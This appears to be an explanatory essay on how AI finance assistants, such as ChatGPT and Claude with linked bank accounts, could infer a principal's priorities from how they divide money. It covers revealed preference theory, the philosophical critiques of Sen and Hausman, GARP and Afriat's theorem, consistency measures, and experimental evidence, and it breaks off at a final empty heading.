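# Inferring a principal's priorities from how they divide scarce resources

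## What a division of scarce resources can show

People and organisations rarely have enough money, time or staff for everything they want to do, and how they divide what they have is some evidence of what they care about. Economists have used such evidence since the 1930s. AI assistants can now use it too, to learn about their *principal*, the person or organisation they act for. An *allocation* is a division of limited money, time or staff among competing uses, such as a household's monthly spending, a manager's week or a charity's budget. The problem is how to infer the principal's priorities from an allocation, and when it is safe to do so.

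If someone asks an assistant to trim a budget or suggest what to do with a spare thousand pounds, the assistant needs some idea of what that person would mind losing. People seldom spell this out, so it is useful to be able to infer it from how they divide their resources.

### What the assistants can read

ChatGPT connected to bank accounts first. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a preview for US Pro subscribers on 15 May 2026. The company added the Plus plan in June, and its help page, *Finances in ChatGPT*, now lists the Free and Go plans as well. Users sign in to their banks through Plaid, which connects apps to banks. ChatGPT can then read balances, transactions, investments and liabilities, and also a credit report if the user separately connects to the credit bureau Experian. The feature cannot move money or pay bills.

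OpenAI invites users to share their goals with ChatGPT but does not require it. A user may mention a plan to buy a car, a debt to their parents or a minimum balance they want to keep in their account, and ChatGPT can store these details as "financial memories" for later conversations.

Claude followed in the autumn, when Anthropic's *Introducing Personal Finance in Claude* (2026) announced a US beta on 5 November for three paid plans. Claude also has read-only access, which covers each linked account's bank, name, type, last four digits, balance, any credit limit and up to two years of transactions. It sees less than ChatGPT does. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Opens Claude Personal Finance Beta to U.S. Subscribers* (2026) reported from Anthropic's help pages that Claude gets no investment holdings, trades, interest rates or account terms. Some of these gaps make priorities harder to infer. Without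 a loan's interest rate, for example, it is hard to tell whether someone who saves instead of repaying is being prudent or losing money by accident.

Anthropic asks for even less about goals on its launch page. It tells new users to connect one account and ask a single question, such as whether they can afford a trip in the spring. Users can mention a goal in the chat, but Claude may not remember it later. According to Era's *How to use Claude Personal Finance with any bank*, Anthropic designed Claude to save nothing to memory from a chat in which it has used the linked accounts. Era sells a competing connection, so it has an interest in making this sound like a defect. If Era is right, Claude won't remember a goal from one such chat in the next, but it will still have access to the transactions.

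Other companies are adding similar features. Keverenge (2026), in *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking*, notes that Google's Gemini can analyse spending through Google Wallet. A week after the Claude launch, Bonk (2026), in *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT*, reported on a new Wallet feature that will let ChatGPT's agents make purchases. A mistaken guess about what someone values does more harm when an agent buys something based on it than when it only affects a pie chart.

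ChatGPT already guesses which spending a user can most easily cut. In the demonstration that OpenAI published at launch, a user asks for a plan to save a little more over the next few months. ChatGPT adds up the spending since 1 February by category and comments on each total in a column headed "What it suggests". It describes groceries and household goods, at about $2,150, as "Normal, but worth tightening". It describes dining and drinks, at about $1,620, as "Very actionable without cutting it entirely", and then proposes a monthly cap. The user has told it nothing about restaurants, so the advice rests on the general knowledge that most people can spare a few meals out more easily than their groceries. The advice is probably sound for most people, but someone who sees their friends only over dinner could have spent the same $1,620 and would find it harder to cut back.

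### Why scarcity makes a choice informative

A purchase is evidence of the buyer's priorities because money is limited. A pound spent on a train ticket cannot also go on a book, rent or savings, so buying the ticket is evidence that the buyer put it above the best of those other uses. With unlimited money, people would buy everything that was of any use to them, and a purchase would show only that the buyer did not think the thing worthless. The evidence is stronger when the limit is tighter. Someone who has £30 left until payday and spends £20 of it on a birthday present gives stronger evidence of valuing the friendship than a millionaire who buys the same present. The same applies to time, since nobody has more than 168 hours in a week.

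The American economist Paul Samuelson built a theory of consumer demand on this idea in 1938. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when another was affordable, the first counts as preferred to the second in this theory, with no need to measure satisfaction or ask about it. A preference inferred this way is called a *revealed preference*. One can also test whether a series of such choices fits any stable set of preferences.

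Inferring priorities from spending requires knowing what the person could have chosen instead, and a bank statement lists only what they bought. It can also misrepresent the choice they made. OpenAI warns that transfers, credit card payments, reimbursements and duplicate pending transactions can all appear as spending. One of its sample remarks for users is "My rent is split with my partner." Without that information, a tenant who pays the landlord in full and gets half back would seem to spend twice as much on housing as they do.

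### The value of the last pound

Samuelson compares whole baskets, but most allocations are a matter of degree. Almost everyone chooses how much food and how much heating to have, rather than choosing one over the other.

Suppose someone has split a sum between two uses, and they value the last pound in the first use more than the last pound in the second. Moving a pound from the second use to the first would leave them better off, and they could keep moving pounds until the advantage ran out. It usually does run out, because the more people have of most things, the less a further unit adds. So if only the total limits the choice, the last pound at the best split brings equal value in every use that gets any money.

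To write this down takes one more term. The *unit cost* of a result is what one more unit of it costs, and it plays the part that price plays for a shopper. Let *v* be the value that the principal puts on one more unit of a result, and *c* its unit cost. A pound buys 1/*c* of a unit, which is worth *v*/*c*. For two results, the condition is

*v*₁ / *c*₁ = *v*₂ / *c*₂

An observer who knows the unit costs can use the condition in reverse. If one more unit of the second result costs four times as much as one more unit of the first, then at the best split it must be worth four times as much to the principal. This is the *marginal trade-off*, which is how much of one result the principal would give up for one more unit of another, starting from the present allocation. The sums the principal spends on each result don't appear in the formula and matter only because they set that starting point.

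The condition is weaker for a use that gets no money. It implies only that the first pound spent there would have brought no more value than the last pound spent elsewhere. Someone who buys no theatre tickets for a year may dislike the theatre, or may love it but live where a seat costs £90. The condition also holds only roughly at best for large indivisible costs such as rent, because a tenant cannot spend one pound less on rent and put it towards something else without moving house.

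### Why a large share need not mean a high priority

A hypothetical woman with asthma has £80 a month to spend on inhalers and taxi rides, which cost £10 each. The table gives the value to her, in arbitrary units, of each successive inhaler and each successive ride.

| | Inhalers | Taxi rides |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 14 |
| Second | 40 | 11 |
| Third | 6 | 9 |
| Fourth | 1 | 8 |
| Fifth | 0 | 6 |
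| Sixth | 0 | 5 |

Her £80 buys eight items, and the eight most valuable are three inhalers and five rides. The third inhaler and the fifth ride are worth 6 each, so the last £10 brings the same value in both uses, as the condition requires. She spends £50 on taxis and £30 on inhalers, but the inhalers bring her 146 units of value and the taxis 48. If she had to give up one altogether, she would readily give up the taxis. Ranking her priorities by share of spending would put taxis first, because she needs only a few inhalers.

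Her spending in a bad month would give a better clue. With £40 she would buy two inhalers and two rides, so her spending on taxis would fall by £30 and her spending on inhalers by only £10. The two years of transactions that Claude can read may well contain months like that, though other things will usually have changed in those months too.

The worked example on Anthropic's launch page can be misread in the same way. A user asks where the month's money went, and Claude finds $4,309.37 of spending, more than half of it on rent and utilities and $1,024.51 on food and drink. The share spent on rent and utilities probably reflects local rents at least as much as how much the user values their home. The food and drink total is also ambiguous because it can include both groceries and a night in a bar.

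### A charity with two services

Organisations' budgets raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. In one year, a hypothetical food charity spends £500,000 on 20,000 food parcels at £25 each and £300,000 on 3,000 debt advice cases at £100 each. A grant that can be spent only on food provides £400,000 of the food money. The charity's director has given an AI assistant access to the accounts and wants help with next year's plan.

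The naive reading of the accounts is that food matters more than advice to this charity, because food gets £5 for every £3 that advice gets. (The woman with asthma divided her money between taxis and inhalers in exactly that ratio.) The reading needs all of these assumptions:

- The accounts cover everything that goes into each service, including donated food and volunteers' hours.
- Somebody chose this split, and did not just carry last year's forward.
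- Whoever chose it was acting on the charity's priorities, and not on a funder's or a single department's.
- The charity was free to spend the whole £800,000 on either service.
- It knew what a parcel and a case cost, and what each does for the people who receive them.
- It made no mistakes in pursuing its own aims.
- Its aims have not changed since it set the budget.
- A bigger sum means a higher priority, whatever a unit costs and however little it takes to meet the need.

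The fourth assumption is false because the grant ties half the budget to food. How much this matters depends on what the charity would have spent on food without the grant. The last assumption is the mistake about the taxis.

Suppose the grant makes no difference and every assumption except the last is true. The equal-value condition then supports a conclusion very different from the naive one. A case costs four times as much as a parcel, so at the present split the charity would give up four parcels for one more case. This doesn't show that advice matters more than food, or which service the trustees would keep if they had to close one, because the trade-off only concerns one more case on top of 3,000 and one more parcel on top of 20,000.

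The difference affects what the assistant recommends. Suppose a donor gives the charity an unrestricted £10,000, and the director asks the assistant how to spend it. An assistant that had concluded "food matters more" would recommend spending all of it on parcels. But by the equal-value condition, the 400 parcels or 100 advice cases that the money could buy are worth about the same to the charity, so last year's accounts give the assistant no reason to recommend one over the other.

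## Choosing which kind of priority to infer

The food charity's accounts gave evidence of which trade-offs the charity would accept. A user might also want an assistant to infer other kinds of priority, and good evidence for one kind may be poor evidence for another.

Maya, a hypothetical nurse, often works nights. After rent, bills and groceries, she has £400 a month left. She spends £300 of it on twenty takeaway meals at £15 each and saves the other £100. She has told her AI assistant that she wants to save £250 a month towards a flat. The assistant could try to infer four things about her, and each would lead it to different advice.

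### Four targets

The least ambitious target is a *forecast* of what she will do next month. If she has bought about twenty takeaways every month for a year, she will probably buy about twenty again, whether she buys them for pleasure, out of tiredness or from habit. The assistant would advise her to keep £300 in her current account and avoid any savings plan that charges for missed payments.

Her *fitted preferences* are those that would make her past allocations the best available to her. If twenty meals and £100 of savings was her best option, the last meal was worth about as much to her as another £15 saved, and she has no reason to cut back. The assistant might look for a cheaper way to buy the same meals, but it wouldn't try to change how she divides her money between meals and savings.

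A person's purchases usually fit many different sets of preferences. *Empirical Welfare Economics* (Chambers and Echenique, 2022) works out when one option beats another under all of them, assuming that more is better and that each extra unit adds less value than the last. This typically leaves many pairs of options unranked. For the same £400, Maya could have had ten meals and £250 of savings, or twenty-five meals and £25. Her choice is evidence that she likes both of these less than what she picked, but not of which of the two she prefers.

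Her *reflective values* are what she would endorse if she thought it over calmly with the figures in front of her. Her remark about saving £250 is some evidence of them. If it reflects them accurately, the assistant should suggest a standing order that moves £250 into savings on payday and leaves her enough for ten meals. But after seeing the figures, she might decide that £250 was never realistic.

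Finally, the assistant could aim at her *wellbeing*, meaning how well her life goes for her. If she would otherwise skip dinner after a night shift, halving the takeaways could be bad for her. If she lies awake worrying about bills, an emergency fund might help her more than a deposit. The assistant might then advise her to keep the takeaways after night shifts, drop the rest and build up the emergency fund first. It would need to know about her sleep and health, which her bank statement doesn't cover. Her preferences may not show what would be good for her either, since people who have gone without for a long time sometimes learn to want less.

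Often the request settles which target is right. "Will I run out before payday?" calls for a forecast, and "Help me save" calls for reflective values. An open question, such as what to do with a spare £1,000, doesn't settle it, so the assistant has to choose a target or ask.

### Whether choice can define preference

Economists have often used one ranking for several of these jobs. *Rationality, preferences and utility theory* explains that they take a person's preference ranking to govern their choices, and when they turn to welfare, they try to help the person move up the same ranking. Some wanted to go further and explain consistent behaviour without referring to anything except behaviour. Martins quotes the British economist Ian Little, who wrote in 1949 that Samuelson's approach was "scientifically more respectable" because it made this possible.

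The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen attacked this view in two essays. *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (Sen, 1973) uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both confess than if both keep quiet. Two selfish prisoners who follow a rule against informing will keep quiet, just as they would if they cared about each other, so someone who inferred their preferences from their choices would wrongly conclude that they did care.

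Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, added the idea of *commitment*, which means acting on a duty or principle even when one expects to be worse off for it. For example, Maya might buy half her meals from a friend's struggling restaurant because she promised to, even though she doesn't much like the food. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes his remark that choice may be a compromise in which personal welfare is "just one" consideration. *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reproduces his wider complaint that economists gave each person a single ordering and expected it to represent their interests, welfare, idea of what should be done and actual choices. He wrote that someone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool". The four things he distinguished are close to the four targets.

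Sen's objections are strongest against inferring wellbeing from spending, and they also make reflective values harder to infer. They barely affect forecasts, because Maya will probably still keep her promise next month. Whether they count against fitted preferences depends on whether a preference can include a commitment.

In *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (2023), the American philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that economists' own practice requires preferences to rank options by everything the person finds relevant, including moral commitments. But he denies that choice alone reveals such a ranking, and he borrows an example from the philosopher Francesco Guala to show why. Vincent eats at Pizza Bella Napoli because he prefers it to Pizza Vesuvio. Tony prefers Vesuvio but also eats at Bella Napoli, because he wrongly believes that Vesuvio is closed. An observer who sees both men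 make the same choice can't tell that their preferences are opposite without knowing what Tony believes.

Maya could be in Tony's position. Suppose she thinks her employer puts £150 of her pay into a savings scheme each month, but the scheme has lapsed. She believes she is already saving £250, so her twenty takeaways are no evidence that she prefers them to the deposit. Hausman's argument therefore applies directly to fitted preferences. It also affects forecasts, because Maya may spend quite differently once she learns about the scheme. In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000), Hausman had already called for economists to abandon the notion of revealed preference.

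In *The Case for Mindless Economics*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) defended relying on choices alone by arguing that the purpose of economics is to explain and predict choices. Findings about the brain, they said, therefore can't refute an economic model that includes no claims about the brain, or establish a new standard of welfare, such as happiness. *How mindless is standard economics really?* replies that standard economics already makes meaningful use of other evidence, because some of its content can't be inferred from any choice procedure. Even if Gul and Pesendorfer are right about economics, they defend only forecasts and preferences fitted to choices. An assistant advising someone on whether to order a takeaway also has to consider whether they will be glad afterwards, which an economist predicting demand can ignore.

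In *In defence of revealed preference theory*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma (2020) concedes more, accepting that economists need to know people's beliefs, but only to describe the options. On her proposal, Tony chose from a list that didn't include Vesuvio, and a preference can still be just a pattern in choices. Hausman objects that Tony and Vincent would then have made different choices, a difference nobody could see by watching them.

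Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, makes a different objection. Thoma wants an option's description to include any feature that would change the person's choice if they believed the option had it. Beck thinks the obvious reason a feature would change the choice is that the person cares about it, so Thoma is relying on people's motives after all.

Thoma's view has the advantage of applying easily to organisations, as Hausman admits. A charity has no mind in which to rank parcels against advice cases. Guala's middle position also covers committees, because it treats preferences as dispositions that depend on beliefs and can be produced by quite different mechanisms.

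For an assistant, this disagreement matters less than what Hausman, Thoma and Beck have in common. All three accept that inferring preferences from choices requires knowing what the person believed about the options. Beck also gives a reason to look for what explains a pattern, even when the pattern fits the observed choices well. Thoma describes a woman who drinks coffee on an ordinary day but tea before an important meeting. Beck points out that someone who had watched her only on ordinary days would conclude that she always prefers coffee. If all of Maya's takeaways date from months when she worked night shifts, they may be a poor guide to what she would want after moving to day shifts.

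### Counting only the choices that hold steady

Suppose Maya decides on Sunday that she will cook on Thursday and save the £15, but on Thursday evening she orders a takeaway. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, proposed a way to take guidance from someone whose choices conflict like this. They call a feature of the situation an *ancillary condition* if it may affect what the person chooses but should not affect how an adviser evaluates the options. Examples are the time of choosing, the way a menu presents the options and which option is the default. Let *C*(*X*, *d*) be the options that the person is willing to choose from a set *X* under conditions *d*. Then *x* is unambiguously chosen over *y*, written *x* P\* *y*, on this condition:

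*x* P\* *y* if and only if *y* is not in *C*(*X*, *d*) for any relevant situation (*X*, *d*) that offers both

This rule ranks *x* above *y* when the person never picks *y* while *x* is available. If Maya never orders from the burger chain when the noodle bar is open at the same price, regardless of the day or how the app lists them, the assistant can recommend noodles. The rule doesn't rank cooking against ordering on Thursday, because she has chosen each over the other.

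Bernheim and Rangel proved that these rankings never form a cycle, however erratic the choices, and that no other rule can rank more pairs without sometimes overruling the person's own choice. If Maya chose consistently within each condition, and could face the same options under all of them, the rule would amount to unanimity, ranking one plan above another only if she strictly preferred it on both Sundays and Thursdays.

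The rule doesn't determine which of two conflicting choices should count. One could trust Maya's choice on Sunday because she made it away from temptation, or her choice on Thursday because she could feel what a hot meal was worth only then. Bernheim and Rangel say that choice patterns alone cannot resolve this. An analyst may exclude some situations, such as those that confuse or manipulate the person, but needs grounds other than the choice patterns to justify it.

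It can also be hard to tell whether a choice has reversed. Bernheim and Rangel treat hunger, but not the time of choosing, as relevant to welfare. Ordering when she is unusually hungry contradicts Maya's Sunday plan only if she meant the plan to cover such evenings. We can't tell from her bank statement, which records neither her plan nor how hungry she was.

The rule is best understood as a cautious version of fitted preferences. Bernheim and Rangel define welfare by choice, so if Maya always chose something bad for her, it would still count as good for her under their rule.

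A bolder assistant might infer Maya's reflective values by working out what she would have chosen if she had reasoned properly, and correct her choices to match. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* objects that this approach assumes a rational agent inside each person, trapped in a psychological shell. Maya's tiredness may not be hiding any settled view about takeaways. She can still form one if someone asks her, so it is safer for the assistant to invite her to reflect than to guess what she would conclude.

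### What people do and what they say

The usual argument for trusting actions over words is that people can say things without giving anything up. Stafford, in *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, imagines someone who talks at length about composers and concertos but whose Spotify account shows 847 hours of Taylor Swift in a year. Maya's £250 could be a similar aspiration. Her spending also involves specific prices and amounts, unlike a general wish to save.

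In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) argue that revealed preferences are "not automatically superior" to stated ones. Their main example is the extra pay that people accept for dangerous work, which economists use to estimate how much people value living longer. Dangerous jobs differ from safe ones in many other ways, the people who take them are not typical, and people judge small changes in risk badly. People also fail to act on their intentions, as when someone who considers life priceless doesn't fasten a seatbelt.

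Most of these problems are milder for takeaways, because Maya knows roughly what a meal costs and doesn't have to judge a tiny risk. But the gap between intention and action is a serious problem here, because it could account for the whole difference between what she spends and what she says.

Stated preferences are more informative when the question includes a trade-off. Abdel Haq and colleagues showed 2,907 Americans pairs of life stories that varied in income, age at death and other respects, and analyzed 29,748 choices about which life they would prefer for themselves. Two people who saw the same pair agreed only 61% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. Some of the disagreement reflects different tastes and some is noise, so a single answer is weak evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 predicted a person's choice better than another person's answer did, but the study didn't establish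 that a model can recover a particular individual's preferences. The choices were also hypothetical.

An assistant could similarly ask Maya whether she would give up ten of her twenty takeaways to save another £150 a month. A yes would be better evidence of her reflective values than her original remark or her bank statement, though the bank statement would probably still predict her behaviour better.

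### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that general-purpose AI assistants should not take a person's preferences as their target. People construct their preferences from their reasons and values, and those preferences shift with time and context. A single numerical score may fail to represent values that a person can't or won't trade off against each other. They also cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that observing behaviour alone is not enough to distinguish someone's values from their mistakes. They want AI systems to follow standards that suit their social role, which for an assistant means the ideal of a good assistant. In Maya's case, these standards might include being honest about how long the deposit will take and leaving the decision to her.

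*Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that interacting with an AI system shapes what people want. If the assistant commented on every takeaway, Maya might come to want fewer of them. Its advice would then match her preferences only because its comments had changed them.

The best reply is that an assistant can't fill its role well without knowing what its principal prefers. It can't work out from a standard of good assistance whether Maya would rather have the dinners or the flat, so it has to find out, even if satisfying her preferences isn't its ultimate aim. Hausman's account also weakens the charge that preferences leave out values, since his rankings include moral commitments, but it doesn't solve the problem of values that people can't compare. Hausman regards a complete ranking as an idealisation, reasonable when someone is choosing from a short list of cars but impossible across everything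 they might face.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly make an exception by accepting that a numerical score can be learned from behaviour in narrow tasks where people are willing to trade their values off against each other. Dividing £400 between takeaways and savings is probably such a task, but dividing a week between a job and a dying parent may not be, even though a calendar would record the time spent on each in hours.

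## Testing whether past allocations fit any stable set of priorities

To work out a trade-off from one year's accounts, an observer has to assume that the charity chose the split that best served its aims. The observer can't test that assumption with one year's accounts, because any split fits some set of aims. Accounts from several years sometimes make a test possible, if unit costs changed in between. If the charity's choices contradict each other, no stable set of aims fits them, and an assistant should find out why before it infers priorities from any of them.

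### How the test works

Suppose the food charity also spends £10,000 a year on cookery courses and breakfast clubs. In the first year, a course costs £2,000 and a club £1,000, and the charity runs four courses and two clubs. In the second year, a course costs £1,000 and a club £2,000, and it runs two courses and four clubs. With courses listed first and costs in thousands of pounds, the charity buys the bundle (4, 2) at unit costs (2, 1), and then the bundle (2, 4) at unit costs (1, 2).

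To test these choices, an assistant would:

1. Record the unit costs and quantities for each year.
2. Work out what each year's bundle would have cost in every other year, and mark the ones that the charity could have afforded.
3. Count the bundle it bought as preferred to the others it could have afforded, and look for a cycle, meaning a chain of preferences that leads back to where it started.

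In the first year, (2, 4) would have cost 2 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 8. The charity spent 10 on (4, 2) instead, so it preferred (4, 2). In the second year, (4, 2) would have cost 1 × 4 + 2 × 2 = 8, but the charity spent 10 on (2, 4), so it preferred (2, 4). These preferences contradict each other, so no stable set of priorities fits both choices, as long as the charity always has a use for more of something.

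Now suppose the charity had run two courses and six clubs in the first year, and six courses and two clubs in the second. It would again have spent 10 each year, but the other year's bundle would have cost 14. These choices pass the test because the charity never chose one bundle when the same money could have bought the other. For the same reason, they don't show which bundle it prefers.

Comparing the years in pairs is enough when there are only two projects, because any longer cycle then contains a contradictory pair, but it can miss contradictions when there are three or more. Suppose the charity adds gardening sessions and spends £13,000 a year across all three projects. The table gives costs in thousands of pounds.

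| | Unit costs | Bundle bought | Cost of year 1's bundle | Cost of year 2's bundle | Cost of year 3's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | (1, 2, 3) | (2, 4, 1) | 13 | 17 | 12 |
| Year 2 | (3, 1, 2) | (1, 2, 4) | 12 | 13 | 17 |
| Year 3 | (2, 3, 1) | (4, 1, 2) | 17 | 12 | 13 |

The charity could have afforded year 3's bundle in year 1, year 2's in year 3, and year 1's in year 2. Its choices in any two of these years are consistent, but the three together form a cycle.

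The *generalised axiom of revealed preference*, usually shortened to GARP, rules out cycles of any length. Let *p*ₜ be the unit costs in period *t*, *x*ₜ the bundle bought, and *p*ₜ · *x*ₛ the cost of period *s*'s bundle at period *t*'s unit costs. Then *x*ₜ is directly revealed preferred to *x*ₛ if *p*ₜ · *x*ₛ ≤ *p*ₜ · *x*ₜ. Write *x*ₜ R *x*ₛ if a chain of such direct preferences leads from *x*ₜ to *x*ₛ. The axiom requires that

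if *x*ₜ R *x*ₛ, then *p*ₛ · *x*ₜ ≥ *p*ₛ · *x*ₛ

If a chain of choices ranks bundle A at least as high as bundle B, the principal must never have bought B when A was cheaper.

### What Afriat proved

The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that passing this test is equivalent to having some consistent aim. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, gives the modern version of the theorem, in which the following are either all true or all false:

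- The choices satisfy GARP.
- For every period there is a number *u*ₜ and a positive number λₜ such that *u*ₛ − *u*ₜ ≤ λₜ *p*ₜ · (*x*ₛ − *x*ₜ) for every pair of periods.
- There is a utility function, a rule that gives every bundle a score, under which each bundle the principal bought was the best they could afford. The function is continuous, it rises as quantities rise, and it is concave, which roughly means that returns diminish.

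In Afriat's inequalities, *u*ₜ is the score of the bundle bought in period *t*, and λₜ is what an extra pound was worth in that period. Another bundle that would have cost more then can score higher by at most the value of the extra pounds. One that would have cost less must score lower by at least the value of the pounds saved.

The inequalities have no solution for the charity's contradictory choices. At the first year's unit costs, the second year's bundle was cheaper by 2, so *u*₂ − *u*₁ ≤ −2λ₁. At the second year's unit costs, the first year's bundle was cheaper by 2, so *u*₁ − *u*₂ ≤ −2λ₂. Adding the two gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

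Because the theorem works in both directions, no other test of the same figures could find an inconsistency in choices that pass this one. The theorem also means that figures like these can't show whether returns diminish. The charity might value a tenth cookery course more than the first, because ten would attract a permanent teacher. If aims like that fit its accounts, some aims with diminishing returns fit them too. This relies on every unit of an item costing the same within a year, so it can fail when there are bulk discounts.

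### How serious a contradiction is

The test is exact, so a principal can fail it because of a trivial slip. In *Goodness-of-Fit in Optimizing Models*, Varian (1990) argues that nobody optimises exactly and that what usually matters is whether someone comes close. He recommends measuring a violation by the amount of money involved.

Afriat's *efficiency index* does this by requiring a larger cost gap before one bundle counts as preferred to another. For a number *e* between 0 and 1, a rejected bundle counts as no better than the chosen one only if it would have cost at most *e* times what the principal spent. The index is the largest *e* at which the choices satisfy the axiom. With the courses and clubs, the charity spent 10 each year and the rejected bundle would have cost 8. If 10*e* is more than 8, each bundle is strictly preferred to the other, which is a contradiction. At *e* = 0.8,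 the rejected bundle costs exactly 10*e*, so the two bundles can tie and the index is 0.8. Varian interprets the shortfall from 1 as a margin of error, here 20% of the budget, and thinks 5% is probably a reasonable limit. The three-project example scores 12/13, or about 0.92, so it also falls outside that limit.

Another measure, which Houtman and Maks introduced in 1985, is the smallest number of observations one must drop to make the rest consistent. In both of the charity examples, that number is one year. The measure is easy to understand, but it can mean discarding a whole year over a discrepancy of a few pounds.

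Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, instead calculate how much money a trader could extract from someone who chooses inconsistently. Suppose a trader who can deal at both years' costs buys (4, 2) for £8,000 at the second year's costs and sells it to the charity for £10,000 at the first year's. The trader then buys (2, 4) for £8,000 at the first year's costs and sells it to the charity for £10,000 at the second year's. The charity has paid £20,000 for what cost the trader £16,000, so the trader gains £4,000, a fifth of the charity's spending. Echenique and colleagues applied the measure to records of household food purchases and found many violations, but most were too small to reject the hypothesis that the shoppers were consistent.

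The efficiency index can equal 1 even when the choices fail the consistency test, if a rejected bundle cost exactly as much as the one bought. The money-pump measure doesn't have this flaw, but Andrews points out that a tiny change in what someone buys can make it jump. The efficiency index also depends on the worst contradiction, so a single bad year can lower it. An assistant should look at which years conflict as well as at the overall score.

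A charity can have priorities and still get a low score. Someone may have made an arithmetic mistake or used a rule of thumb. The accounts may also leave out something that changed what the projects were worth. For example, if a local school stopped serving breakfast between the two years, the charity had a good reason to run more clubs even though they had become more expensive. Different people may also have set the two budgets.

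### When passing means little

Some records pass because almost any choices would have passed. Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, proposed checking for this by measuring how often random choices would fail. This failure rate is the test's *power*.

The test has low power for two years of courses and clubs. Suppose someone picks a point at random on each year's budget line, which is the set of bundles that use up the whole £10,000, with fractions of a course allowed. The charity could also have afforded one third of each line in the other year. The choices contradict each other only if both points fall in those thirds, which has a probability of 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/9, so a random chooser would pass the test eight times out of nine.

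The test has zero power if unit costs stay the same and income rises every year. Suppose a parcel always costs £25 and an advice case £100, while the charity's total rises from £800,000 to £840,000 and then £880,000. Leaving its food grant aside, the charity could spend everything on parcels one year and everything on advice the next, and it would still pass. In any year, it could have afforded the bundles it chose in earlier years but not those it chose in later ones. Every revealed preference therefore runs from a later bundle to an earlier one, so the preferences can't form a cycle.

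Small changes in unit costs don't help the test much. Suppose the total goes straight from £800,000 to £880,000 while a parcel rises to £26 and a case to £103. Any mix the charity buys with the full £880,000 would have cost at least £846,000 at the old unit costs, more than the £800,000 it had. Blundell, Browning and Crawford (2001), in *Non-Parametric Engel Curves and Revealed Preference*, explain that income growth is often so large compared with changes in relative prices that budget lines seldom cross. If a charity has grown steadily for ten years, a perfect record may therefore not be evidence that its priorities were consistent.

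Blundell and colleagues made their test more demanding by setting each period's total so that a neighbouring period's bundle was just affordable. They could do this because they had estimated from British survey data how households would spend any given total. An assistant could do something similar by asking the charity's director a hypothetical question. Suppose a parcel cost £28 and a case £80, and the charity again had £800,000, free of conditions. It could just afford last year's 20,000 parcels and 3,000 cases. Parcels are now more expensive relative to cases, so any affordable plan with more than 20,000 parcels would have cost less than £800,000 last year, when the charity turned it down. If the director picks such a plan, the answer contradicts last year's accounts, though a hypothetical answer is weaker evidence than a real budget.

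Adding up many decisions can also hide inconsistency. Blundell and colleagues describe a large population in which everyone picks at random from their budget line. Few individuals would be consistent, but their average spending would look as though it came from one well-behaved utility function. An organisation's yearly totals, summed from hundreds of small purchases, might look consistent for the same reason.

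*How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?* warns that passing a consistency test could be either a triumph for economic theory or a sign that almost any behaviour would pass. Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021), in *Are consumers rational?*, address this by assuming that a consumer behaves randomly and concluding that the consumer is approximately consistent only if the data are strong enough to reject that assumption. An assistant should probably do the same, since building a plan on priorities that don't exist is worse than asking an unnecessary question.

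### Two experiments

Experimenters can avoid the problem of steady costs by setting costs that vary. In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) asked 176 volunteers from economics courses to divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous fellow participant. Each point was worth ten cents. A token might be worth three points to the person who kept it and one to the recipient, or the other way round, so giving cost more in some decisions than in others. Most participants made eight decisions, and those in the last session made eleven. At the end, the experimenters chose one decision at random and carried it out.

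Of the 176 participants, 18 violated at least one of the consistency axioms, and for 14 of them a tiny change in their choices would have removed the violations. Three had an efficiency index below 0.95, and the lowest score was 0.83. This is strong evidence of consistency, because 78.1% of simulated random choosers violated the axioms when making eight decisions, as did 94.7% when making eleven.

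The participants had consistent but very different priorities. Forty kept every token, 25 always made the two payoffs equal, and 11 gave each token to whoever would get more points from it. When a token was worth the same to both people, six of those 11 kept everything, so an observer who saw only those decisions could not have told them from the 40 selfish participants.

People are not always this consistent. Andreoni and Miller report that in Sippel's 1997 experiments, with eight goods ranging from Coca-Cola to video games, 95% of participants violated the axiom. That figure doesn't show how large the violations were.

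*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) tested a much broader group: 1,182 adults from a Dutch panel designed to represent the population. In each of 25 online rounds, participants divided points between two accounts at rates that changed each round. At the end, the computer picked one round and paid the participant 25 cents for each point in one of that round's two accounts, which were equally likely to be chosen.

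The average efficiency index was 0.881, compared with 0.659 for 25,000 simulated random choosers, all of whom violated the axiom at least once. Only 22.8% of the participants had no violations, and 45.2% scored above 0.95. Choi and colleagues found that people aged 16 to 34 averaged 0.920 and those over 65 averaged 0.843, and that people with higher incomes and more education tended to score higher. If these differences carry over to ordinary spending, an assistant that assumes people choose consistently will misread some groups more often than others.

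Higher scores were also associated with greater wealth. For 517 households, Choi and colleagues compared savings, property and other non-pension wealth with the score of whoever mainly handled the finances. After adjusting for income, education, occupation and family circumstances, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 18% more household wealth (*p* = 0.017). Adjusting for income from earlier years as well made little difference. Choi and colleagues interpret the association as evidence of a general ability to make good decisions. The study can't rule out other explanations, since it didn't change anyone's consistency and then track their wealth, but it suggests that the scores measure more than skill at an unfamiliar computer task.

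### What passing does and does not establish

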